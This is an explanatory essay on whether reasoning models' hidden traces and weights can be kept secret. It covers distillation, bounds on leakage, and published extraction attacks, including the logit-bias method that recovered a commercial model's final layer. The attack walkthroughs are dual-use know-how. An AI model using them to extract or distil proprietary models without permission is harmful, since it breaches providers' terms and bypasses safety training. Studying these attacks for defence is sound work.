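# Can a model's intermediate computation be kept hidden when its final outputs are public?

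## What is hidden, from whom and why?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long working text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. In the trace, the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops approaches that fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the best-known sellers of these models, hide the trace from customers and show them the answer, sometimes with a short summary of the reasoning. Secrecy matters to these companies because a rival could train a model on the trace. It also matters to users because the trace can contain their private details.

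### One query from start to finish

Software developers mostly reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. The customer's program sends text to the provider, the company that runs the model, and gets text back. The customer never has a copy of the model. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the company's developer guide, includes a sample query for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462.

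The provider's software first splits the query into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer produces the logits, one score for every token the model could write next. A standard formula converts these scores to probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where z is the score. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because each round adds only one token to the text, even a complete trace records a small fraction of what the network computed.

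The model first generates the tokens that form the trace. For the sample query, the trace would contain the steps of Euclid's algorithm: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 with no remainder, so the answer is 21. The model then generates its answer the same way, with the trace still in its input. If the customer has asked for a summary of the trace, a different model writes it, as is the case at Anthropic.

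In Anthropic's sample, the summary gives all three divisions because there is little to leave out. Summaries for longer problems omit more. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found that the summaries returned by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of about 592 tokens, and that the typical trace was about 4.2 times as long as its summary.

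The customer receives the answer, a token count for billing and often an encrypted copy of the trace, which the customer cannot read but can send back with the next request. All three companies charge for the full trace, however much of it they display. Google, for instance, bases its price on the full count of thinking tokens, even though it returns only a summary (*Gemini thinking*). The hidden computation is everything else between query and answer, namely the trace in readable form and the underlying activations and logits.

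How much of this an observer gets depends on where the observer stands.

| Observer | Query and answer | Summary | Trace | Activations and logits | Length and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Yes | On request | No | No, bar a few token scores on some services | Token count, response time |
| Rival developer | For its own queries | On request | No | As for a customer | As for a customer, over as many queries as it can buy |
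| Network eavesdropper | No | No | No | No | Size and timing of encrypted packets |
| Outside auditor | For its own tests | On request | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | As for a customer, or more by agreement |
| Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the model runs | Yes |

A rival developer is a customer with a different purpose and a larger budget, so a provider has trouble shutting out rivals without inconveniencing other customers. The auditor's access is the least settled because it depends on what the provider agrees to. The table applies only to models that stay on the provider's servers. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, run it and read everything, including its activations.

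### Four ways to lose the secret

Suppose a user asks an assistant for 17 × 24. The assistant's memory feature adds notes from earlier chats to the model's input, and one note contains the user's phone number. The user sees only the reply, "408", but the hidden trace reads: "Note on file: phone 555-0142, likes short answers. 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408. Reply with the number only."

Exact recovery means obtaining that trace word for word, or nearly so. Someone who does this learns the phone number, the method and the length.

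Content leakage is narrower. An outsider learns that the number is 555-0142, perhaps by using a cleverly worded request to make the model repeat it, but learns nothing about how the model multiplied.

In capability transfer, a rival acquires the model's skill. It collects thousands of solved multiplication problems from the assistant and trains its own model on them until that model multiplies better. The rival may never see a true trace, but it could write substitutes, such as "17 × 25 = 425, minus 17 is 408". This is correct arithmetic and good training material, though it isn't what the assistant's model wrote.

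Metadata leakage reveals facts about the trace other than its text. For example, the bill might list 45 hidden tokens, or the reply might take a second longer than usual. One such figure reveals little, but figures from many queries would show which questions are hard for the model.

Protection against one of these can be useless against another. A filter that deletes phone numbers from traces stops the content leak in this example but leaves every line a copier would want. Rounding token counts doesn't protect the phone number. The distinction also matters when reading results, because researchers who report "stealing reasoning" may mean any of the four. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tried to produce traces that are useful for training, whether or not they match the real ones.

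Exact recovery is also the hardest of the four to prove, because an outsider who claims to have a closed model's trace has no original to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran part of their study on DeepSeek-R1, whose open traces let them score their reconstructions against the real text.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often distil their own large, expensive models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body to which the big American developers belong, distinguishes this authorised kind from adversarial distillation, in which someone trains on a model's outputs without permission and often in breach of its terms of use. An engineer at the provider has better training material than an outsider, because the engineer can use the teacher's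 activations or its full table of probabilities for each token, while the outsider has only the text the API returns.

An outsider can try to copy a model with a simple method. They send it many questions, save its answers, and train their own model on the pairs. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power they have for training.

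Traces make better training text than answers do. A student model that sees only "17 × 24 = 408" has to find a method for itself, while one that sees the split into 340 and 68 can imitate the method. In earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, students trained on step-by-step traces did substantially better than students trained on final answers alone. This is why the Forum describes traces as a prime target. It reports that copiers ask the model to show its reasoning, give it a draft chain of reasoning to criticise and improve, or have it grade other models' work and explain the grade. The last two methods produce new reasoning in the visible answer, so they would work even if the hidden trace never leaked.

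The Forum says it is worried about safety, because a copy can learn a skill such as writing attack code from the teacher without the training that makes the teacher refuse to use it. Its members also have a commercial interest in preventing copying. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic accused several competing labs of large-scale distillation campaigns against its models.

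### Why providers hide the trace

OpenAI began hiding reasoning traces with its o1 model and explained why in the post that introduced it, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The company named three considerations: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. Most of the explanation concerned monitoring. A developer who can read the trace might catch a model working out how to manipulate a user. OpenAI argued that this requires the model to be free to write its reasoning in unaltered form, so the company could not train the trace to follow policy or please users. It also did not want to show customers a trace without that training.

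This sort of monitoring requires that nobody trains the trace to look presentable, but it doesn't obviously require keeping the trace hidden from other readers. The argument for secrecy therefore depends on a guess that a company whose customers read the raw text will eventually want to clean it up. That guess seems reasonable, but it concerns how companies behave and doesn't show that monitoring itself needs secrecy.

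The companies have become more direct about competitive advantage as a reason for hiding reasoning since 2024, when it received only a two-word mention. OpenAI says in its current developer guide that the service discards stored reasoning when a customer switches to another model family or another organisation, and calls this "one of our safeguards against distillation". Anthropic warns that its recent models may refuse requests that try to draw the reasoning out into the answer, and it has a refusal category for such cases, "reasoning_extraction".

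The remaining reason to hide traces is that they can contain private or harmful material. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, point out that traces can hold user data, tool outputs and secrets from the surrounding context, often in more detail than the answer does. They also found hazardous information in the traces behind some answers that safely refused a request. Using a flaw that no longer works, they decoded 315,320 encrypted traces from session logs that developers had posted publicly, and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials such as passwords and access keys. Some of the personal details came from the model's memory, much as the phone number above did, and appeared nowhere in what the user had typed.

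That finding is an argument against hiding traces as well as for it. The developers who posted those logs could not read the encrypted parts, so they could not check them before publishing. Hiding a trace protects its contents from strangers only while the encryption holds, and meanwhile it keeps the data's owner from noticing that the data is there.

### From o1 to late 2026

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, showing users a model-written summary instead of its reasoning trace. In January 2025, DeepSeek let everyone read R1's reasoning. For a few months, Anthropic and Google did much the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026), and Google showed Gemini's raw thoughts in AI Studio, its workbench for developers.

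Anthropic replaced raw reasoning with summaries starting with the Claude 4 models. Google did the same in AI Studio in 2025, and developers protested. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic", according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. He argued that very few people using the Gemini app read the thoughts anyway. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's API returned a summary unless the customer declined it, but from Opus 4.7 on it returns no reasoning text by default. Anthropic says the main benefit is that the answer starts to arrive sooner.

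By December 2026, the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google APIs had all come to omit reasoning summaries by default. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an empty summary field unless the customer changes a setting. OpenAI includes a summary for GPT-6.2 Astra only when the request asks for one, and may first require the customer's organisation to be verified. The current edition of Google's guide *Gemini thinking*, whose examples use Gemini 3.8 Flash, also describes summaries as off by default. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers a setting that returns the raw trace, and Google's guide describes none.

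### What customers and researchers give up

Hiding the trace mainly deprives customers of a way to check the work. If a trace for the divisor problem contained the line 462 = 3 × 147 + 31, a reader would find the slip in seconds. A customer with only a wrong final number has to redo the calculation, and most paid queries are much longer than this one. Google's staff conceded in *Massive Regression*, the thread on the company's developer forum where the protests gathered, that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and test Gemini's assumptions. Customers can't check the bill either. Soon after o1's release, the programmer Simon Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers pay for reasoning tokens they never see.

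Researchers outside the companies who want to know whether traces accurately reflect how a model reaches its answers have to study open models and hope that closed models behave similarly.

Even a raw trace is a limited check on a model. OpenAI's case for monitoring depends on the trace being "faithful and legible", and neither is guaranteed. In a blog note on the paper *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Willison (2026) quotes a recovered GPT-5.5 trace about building a web page: "Need create components. Need include keyboard support." A developer could follow that with some effort. A summary has the same weaknesses as the trace, plus any omissions or errors by the summarising model, and the customer cannot tell which faults came from the trace and which from the summary.

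Kilpatrick told the forum that the case for raw thoughts in AI Studio made "perfect sense". He wrote in *Massive Regression* that he could easily imagine access to raw thoughts becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems as models do more of their work in the reasoning steps.

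## How much can an answer reveal about the computation behind it, in principle?

A model can work out 36 + 59 in more than one way. It might add the units (6 + 9 = 15), write the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), or it might round 59 up to 60, get 96 and subtract 1. Both traces end in 95, so a customer who sees only "95" cannot tell which one the model wrote. Statisticians would call the trace non-identifiable, because different values of it produce the same observations and no analysis of those observations can tell them apart.

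### One answer, many computations

Suppose an outsider obtained a perfect copy of the model and found that it solves this sum by carrying in 70% of its attempts and by rounding in the other 30%. Seeing "95" would leave those odds unchanged, because both methods always give 95. Even a perfect copy therefore doesn't let the outsider recover the exact trace of a past run, because the tokens in that trace were sampled at random and running the copy again samples new ones.

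A small extra clue, such as a summary that mentions rounding, can reveal which method the model used. The token count on the bill would also reveal it if carrying always took 30 tokens and rounding always took 18.

The outputs don't fully determine the arrangement of units inside the network either. Each layer contains many units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, every output of the network stays the same. A layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in more than 10^2,567 ways, and someone who had asked the model every possible question still couldn't tell which ordering the provider uses.

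The ordering doesn't matter to someone copying a model. It matters more that networks can reach the same answers by different arithmetic, and that a model's explanation need not match the arithmetic it used. *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks*, a ByteByteGo newsletter's account of Anthropic's research, reports that Claude adds numbers along parallel approximate paths but describes carrying digits when asked to explain the sum. A reader could therefore have the answer and a fluent explanation and still be wrong about the activations.

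### A ceiling on what leaks

Information theory gives a limit on how much the visible material can reveal about a trace. It measures uncertainty as entropy, written H, in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and the 70/30 choice between carrying and rounding has about 0.88. The mutual information between two things, written I, is how much learning one reduces the entropy of the other.

Let X be the query, T the trace, Y the answer, S the summary and M the metadata, such as a token count. Then

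I(T; Y,S,M | X) ≤ H(Y,S,M | X),

where the bar means "for someone who already has the query". The proof is short. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the left side equals H(Y,S,M | X) minus H(Y,S,M | X,T), and entropy is never negative. In plain terms, nobody can learn more about the trace than the total information in what they receive.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 traces average about 6,130 tokens, and the summaries they made of R1 traces have a median length of 537 tokens. The worked example here uses those two lengths and assumes a 300-token answer, a bill that can report any token count below 32,768, and 1.5 bits of entropy per token of text.

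| Item | Size | Entropy in bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 6,130 tokens | 9,195 |
| Summary | 537 tokens | 806 |
| Answer | 300 tokens | 450 |
| Token count | one of 32,768 values | 15 |
| Summary, answer and count together | | 1,271 |

The visible material can supply at most 14% of the information in the trace, which leaves at least 7,900 bits unknown. If all the plausible traces were equally likely, an outsider would have to choose among more than 2^7,900 of them, so exact recovery from these three items alone would be hopeless.

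The rate of 1.5 bits per token is illustrative, but changing it barely affects the 14% as long as the same rate applies to all the text. The percentage is then nearly the ratio of the lengths, 837 tokens to 6,130, and stays close to 14% at half a bit or 3 bits per token. It can change a lot if the rates differ, and a summary, being condensed, may well carry more bits per token than a rambling trace. At 3 bits per token for the summary and answer and half a bit for the trace, the ceiling rises to 2,526 bits out of 3,065, or 82%.

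Measurements suggest that a flat rate describes real traces poorly. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) covers 45.9 million tokens from three smaller models distilled from R1. The most predictable 60% of the tokens contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the open model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, with most of the uncertainty in a few "forking tokens" where the reasoning could branch. Some of the uncertainty comes from phrasing rather than reasoning. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates the choice to insert a connective such as "Wait", the choice of which connective, and the choice of content, such as "12" instead of "7". A plain bit count adds these together, so part of the missing 7,900 bits is phrasing of no value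 to a copier.

Someone trying to reconstruct a hidden trace can easily guess the predictable parts. For example, any competent model will write 340 after "17 × 20 =". But those tokens are predictable only given the correct preceding text. A guesser who chooses a wrong step will go on to write a predictable continuation of a different trace. Reconstructions should therefore share many words and numbers with the original but differ from it in the order and choice of steps. Experiments on open models can test this prediction.

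The ceiling limits only how much information an answer can carry, so it does not prevent the answer from leaking content from the hidden computation. A seven-digit phone number takes about 23 bits, so a 300-token answer at 1.5 bits per token can hold nineteen of them.

The calculation also leaves out the encrypted copy of the trace that many customers hold. If the key is 256 bits long, that copy leaves at most 256 bits of uncertainty about the trace, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every key. The customer then already has nearly all the information, and the trace stays hidden because the search would take so much computing power.

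### Why a copier can ignore the ceiling

A student model trained on the rounding method can learn to add just as well as one trained on carrying, so it doesn't need to know which correct derivation the original model used. Zhang and colleagues could therefore aim for traces that are useful for training without needing the real ones.

Repeated queries also help someone trying to copy the model's skill more than someone trying to recover a particular trace. Every answer comes from the same model, so each one is further evidence about its skill. But the model writes each trace separately, so later queries reveal nothing about the first trace.

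Suppose a copier assumes that the teacher behaves like one of 2^1,000 candidate programs, which is the number of programs that fit in 1,000 bits. The copier asks random questions and discards every candidate that gets one wrong. A candidate that errs on more than 1% of questions survives each one with a probability below 99%, and survives m questions with a probability below 0.99^m. The number of questions that is enough to eliminate all such candidates is

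m = (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where |F| is the number of candidates, ε the error rate the copier will tolerate and δ the accepted chance of failure. With both ε and δ at 1%, m is about 70,000. The length of the hidden trace appears nowhere in the formula.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this form, with an extra factor of 2, in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. The result covers only how much data the copier needs. Nobody can test 2^1,000 programs, so the copier may have enough answers to determine the skill but no practical way to extract it.

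### Learning with and without the steps

Joshi and colleagues represent a reasoning model as a next-token generator, a fixed rule that reads a string and outputs one more token. The rule runs T times, and the last token is the answer. A learner receives either questions with answers or questions with complete traces. In both cases, it is judged by whether it gets the final answer right on new questions.

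Counting candidates doesn't work for infinite families of rules, so the usual substitute is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For a family of VC dimension d, Joshi and colleagues show that a learner needs at most on the order of d × T examples if it sees only answers, and d × log T if it sees traces. They also construct families where growth on the order of d × T is unavoidable, because any learner with fewer than dT/2 answers is likely to get at least a quarter of new questions wrong.

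The reason is that a complete trace of T steps gives the learner T separate training examples, each pairing the text so far with the correct next token. If the learner sees only the answer, it has to consider every path the hidden steps could have taken, and there are up to 2^T paths when each step has two possible tokens.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) sharpened both results. The number of examples needed does not depend on T when traces are available. With answers alone, it can grow at almost any rate, from no growth to growth proportional to T, depending on the family.

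One of their constructions shows the gap clearly. Each generator in the family has its own infinite string of bits. If the input matches the start of that string, the generator outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. After T steps, the answer is only the bit T places further on, while the trace contains all T bits up to and including that one. The family's VC dimension is 1 for a single step and T for answers after T steps.

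Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no measure in the style of the VC dimension determines, for every family, whether the number of answers a copier needs grows more slowly than T. A provider has no general formula for calculating in advance how much hiding its traces would slow a copier.

The difference in computing time can be starker than the difference in data. Joshi and colleagues study generators that take a weighted sum of the last d bits, add a constant b, and print 1 if the result is at least zero. The weights are secret. Suppose d is 3, the last three bits are 1, 0, 1, and the trace continues with 0. Then w₁ + w₃ + b < 0. Every step of every trace gives another such inequality, and standard linear programming can find, in reasonable time, weights that satisfy them all.

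Without the trace, the learner lacks the bits that go into the inequalities. Joshi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can then learn the family in general, or even predict answers noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that certain simple circuits are hard to learn, which follows if, for example, the RSA encryption function is hard to invert. About d² answers still contain enough information to learn a function in the family, however long the trace, so hiding the steps protects the skill much as encryption protects a message, by making the information hard to extract.

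Joshi and colleagues obtain the same bound for a finite list of candidates with or without traces, but traces can still help. Two candidates that disagree on very few answers may disagree on most traces, so a trace can expose a bad candidate much sooner. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) found that the bound misses this benefit because the proof limits the learner's errors on the whole trace, although only errors in the answer count in the end.

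Their measure of this is CoT information (from "chain of thought"). Each candidate that gets more than a share ε of questions wrong has some probability p of matching the teacher on both trace and answer for a random question. The CoT information is the smallest value of −ln p among these candidates, and it replaces ε in the formula for m. If every candidate with more than 1% wrong answers also departs from the teacher's trace at least half the time, the CoT information is at least 0.69. Using 0.69 instead of 0.01 in the formula reduces the 70,000 examples to about 1,000.

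A trace that has nothing to do with the answer gives the learner no advantage, but if the trace spelled out the teacher's whole program, one example would be enough. Altabaa and colleagues also prove that if the learner has too few examples for the available CoT information, some wrong candidate may still fit everything it has seen.

They tested the measure on two families small enough for a computer to check every candidate. The first consisted of finite automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read a string and then accept or reject it. The trace was the list of those states. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that one example with its trace would be worth about 600 examples without traces, and in simulation the advantage was between 100 and 1,000. The second was a family of linear thresholds like the one above, with a window of 8 bits and 16 steps.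 Its predicted advantage was a factor of 6, and the measured one was about 5. Traces helped in both cases, but the gain differed about a hundredfold between the two toy problems, which is a good reason not to apply either number to a commercial model.

Altabaa and colleagues also revealed only the first part of each automaton's trace. The benefit rose with each state revealed but soon began to level off, so most of it came from the early steps. A provider that shows half of a trace may therefore give away much more than half of the trace's training value.

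Training on traces can also hurt learning. Suppose the student's family contains rules that give the right answers but none that can reproduce the teacher's traces. Then a student that tries to match the traces has no guarantee of learning anything, while one that trains only on the answers still has that guarantee. A small student might be in this position when the trace is very long.

### Students that start with most of the skill

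The hardness results describe the worst case. They show that some skills can't be learned from answers alone, so copying a model from its answers isn't guaranteed to work for every skill. But they don't show that school algebra or ordinary programming is one of those skills. The setting they study also differs from a commercial API in several ways.

One difference between the theorems and practice is the form of the answer. Hanneke and colleagues acknowledge that their model allows a single correct answer of one symbol, whereas a theorem may have many valid proofs. Commercial models' answers usually include some working. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a reply from GPT-5.4 mini to a problem about parallel vectors. The visible answer sets up the condition, reduces it to −24k = 8 and concludes k = −1/3. A copier who trains on such replies is training on intermediate steps, even though the reasoning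 trace stays hidden. This seems to me the largest difference, and it favours the copier.

Summaries fall between the two cases in the theory. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) determines how many complete traces a learner needs, and again the number does not grow with the length of the trace. It lists partial traces, noisy traces and models that choose tokens at random as open problems. Commercial summaries are partial and probably noisy traces from models that choose tokens at random.

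The largest difference between the theorems about answers alone and actual copying is what the learner already knows. The theorems assume a learner with a list of candidates and no reason to prefer one over another, while a copier starts with a pretrained model that can already add, manipulate equations and write programs. That model may need only enough evidence to choose the right method more often from those it knows.

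*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student of this kind. The student attempts each problem many times, a checker marks only the final answers, and the student trains on the attempts that succeed, so it needs no trace from a teacher. Training depends on coverage, meaning how readily the student's own attempts include correct traces. Poor coverage means training takes a lot of computation, though with the paper's method most of that computation is needed at the start and hardly grows as the copier asks for higher accuracy. A copier could use a commercial model's visible answers as the answer key.

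Rajaraman and colleagues' other main result concerns a student that can request traces. In the standard approach, the number of traces needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error rate. If the student instead tests itself first and requests traces only for the problems it fails, the number grows roughly with ln(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that replaces a factor of 1,000 with one of about 7. The student still needs a large supply of problems with checkable answers. If a service did leak its traces, limiting how many each customer could collect would slow a copier using this method much less than one using the standard approach.

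A more general result points the same way but is easy to overstate. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) credits Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) with showing that reinforcement learning from final outcomes needs no more data than learning from feedback on every step, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. These factors, which theorists often treat as minor, can be large. For a trace of 6,130 steps, even a factor equal to the number of steps would turn 1,000 examples into about 6 million.

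Coverage is therefore the best guide to where hiding the trace still protects a skill. If a student finds a correct solution once in 20 attempts, the copier can generate usable traces with little compute and check them against the answers. If the student succeeds only once in a billion attempts, the answers are almost useless, and a single trace from the teacher could supply a step the student would almost never find by itself.

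## What has model stealing recovered of a model's internals?

Researchers who study model stealing, also known as model extraction, try to calculate a model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, from its outputs. This differs from training a new model on those outputs, which produces a different model with similar skills. Researchers have recovered every weight of some small networks, and in 2024 they recovered one layer of several commercial language models. Related methods reconstruct the hidden instructions that a developer places before the user's text.

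### Solving equations for simple models

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked prediction services run by Amazon and BigML. A customer uploaded a table of data, and the service trained a simple model on it, such as a logistic regression. A logistic regression multiplies each input in x by its weight in w, adds the products and a constant β, and converts the total to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)). The services returned this probability to many decimal places.

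Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, so each reply gives one linear equation in the unknowns w and β. Suppose a model with a single input returns 0.269 for x = 0 and 0.731 for x = 1. The left side is −1 for the first query and 1 for the second, so β = −1 and w = 2. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so recovering them takes d + 1 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts and then tried to steal them. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They also tried the obvious defence of returning only a label, such as "spam", without a probability. Copies made from labels alone still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of inputs, but making them took up to 100 times as many queries.

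### Finding where a small network bends

Most work on stealing neural networks is about networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. If an attacker gradually changes one input to the network, the graph of the network's output is made of straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off.

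If a network's output is f(x) = 3 × max(2x − 4, 0), it stays at 0 until x = 2 and then rises by 6 for each unit increase in x. The attacker can find this bend by computing (f(x + ε) + f(x − ε) − 2f(x))/ε for a tiny ε, which gives 0 on a straight stretch and 6 at x = 2. If the sum inside the unit were 2x + 5y − 4, the same calculation in the y direction would give 15 at the bend, and the attacker would know from the 6 and the 15 that the two weights are in the ratio 2 to 5.

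The attacker can't determine the sign of the weights from the size of the bend, because 3 × max(4 − 2x, 0) bends by the same amount in the same place. In a full network, other units add slopes on both sides of the bend, so the attacker needs further tests to find the sign. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and attack the next layer as if it were the first.

Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov presented this attack at the Crypto conference in 2020. Its computing time grew exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced that growth to polynomial and applied the improved attack to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

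Until recently, nearly all these attacks assumed that the attacker knew the number and width of the network's layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) drops this assumption. The attacker guesses a layer's width, starts the extraction and looks for signs of a wrong guess. For example, if the guess is three units too wide, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. The attack extracted a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, about 55,000 parameters in all, in 44 minutes with 8.4 million queries.

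Attackers who see only labels have made slower progress. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reports extracting nearly a million parameters from the shape of the boundaries between labels. But Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that in the earlier paper's experiments on trained networks, the sign-finding step read the network's internal states, which an outsider cannot do. Their own attack uses only labels at every step. It works on networks with four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each, and the copies gave the same label as the original on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, which doesn't directly measure agreement on real pictures.

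Depth is a further problem. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single unit that is almost always on can stall a label-only attack, and that finding an input where such a unit switches gets exponentially harder in deeper networks. The paper's partial workaround is to infer the missing weights from later layers.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists more basic reasons why none of these attacks work on language models. The input is a string of tokens, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny ε. The networks also contain attention and other components that the attacks can't handle, their outputs have limited precision, and they are orders of magnitude larger than any network in this line of work.

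### One layer of a commercial language model

Carlini and colleagues therefore started with the last layer of the language model, which multiplies a list of numbers h, the final hidden state, by a table of weights W to get the logits, z = Wh. The number of entries in h is the model's width, and z has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the open LLaMA models have widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Because z has many more entries than h, the logits can't all vary independently, and the width can be worked out from the pattern in them.

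A model with five tokens and two hidden dimensions is enough to show this. The table lists its weights, which the outsider cannot see, and its logits for three queries.

| Token | Row of W | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | −4 |

For every token, the logit in query 3 equals the logit in query 2 minus the logit in query 1, because the hidden states behind the three queries, (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1), follow the same pattern. With only two hidden dimensions, every further state is a mix of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by W preserves the mix. A thousand more queries would therefore add only mixes of the same two columns. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a mix of the others. Here the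 rank is 2, which equals the model's width.

The outsider can also use the logits from queries 1 and 2 as a substitute for W. Token A then gets the pair (1, 3) instead of (1, 0), and B gets (2, 1) instead of (0, 1). These pairs are wrong, but the relations between tokens are right, since C is A plus B and D is twice A minus B in both versions. The outsider has W·G, where G is an unknown 2 × 2 table. More queries won't reveal G, because a model with output weights W·G and hidden states G⁻¹h would produce identical logits.

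With a real model, rounding errors mean that no column is an exact mix of the others, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how much of the variation in a table lies along each independent direction. They looked for the point where the amounts drop to almost nothing. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions. They traced the missing dimension to the way the model normalises its hidden states. On GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, the drop came after 757, and closer inspection showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

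### From log-probabilities to logits

No commercial API returned complete lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities ("logprobs") for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers block or encourage particular words by adding a number, called a logit bias, to any token's logit. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features.

Suppose the toy model's API shows logprobs for only the top two tokens. In query 2, token E has the lowest logit, −1, so the API would not return it. Adding a bias of 10 raises E's logit to 9, and the API now returns E and D. Converting logits to logprobs subtracts the same amount from each, so the two logprobs still differ by 9 − 5 = 4. Subtracting the bias gives −6, the unbiased gap between E and D. With five visible tokens, one used as the reference, each query reveals four new logits.

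With OpenAI's permission, they ran the attack on five models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

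OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. To protect the weights, the researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage.

The layer is a small part of a model. In a LLaMA model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, W holds about 131 million of the 7 billion weights, or roughly 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. In a blog post with the same title, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they explain that the attack relies on the last step being linear, so it cannot get past the non-linear steps below to recover a second layer.

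Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of token probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two, and that faulty outputs had inflated the estimate. This is plausible, but OpenAI has never confirmed it. Their further guess that the model has about 7 billion active parameters depends on the width being 4,096.

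Finlayson and colleagues also saw a benefit for customers. The set of logits a model can produce works as a fingerprint, because almost any change to W alters it. If a model's logits change while the fingerprint stays the same, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the network. If the fingerprint also changes, the provider has retrained or replaced the model. An auditor could check this without seeing any weights.

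### What withholding the numbers achieved

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine logit bias with logprobs. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

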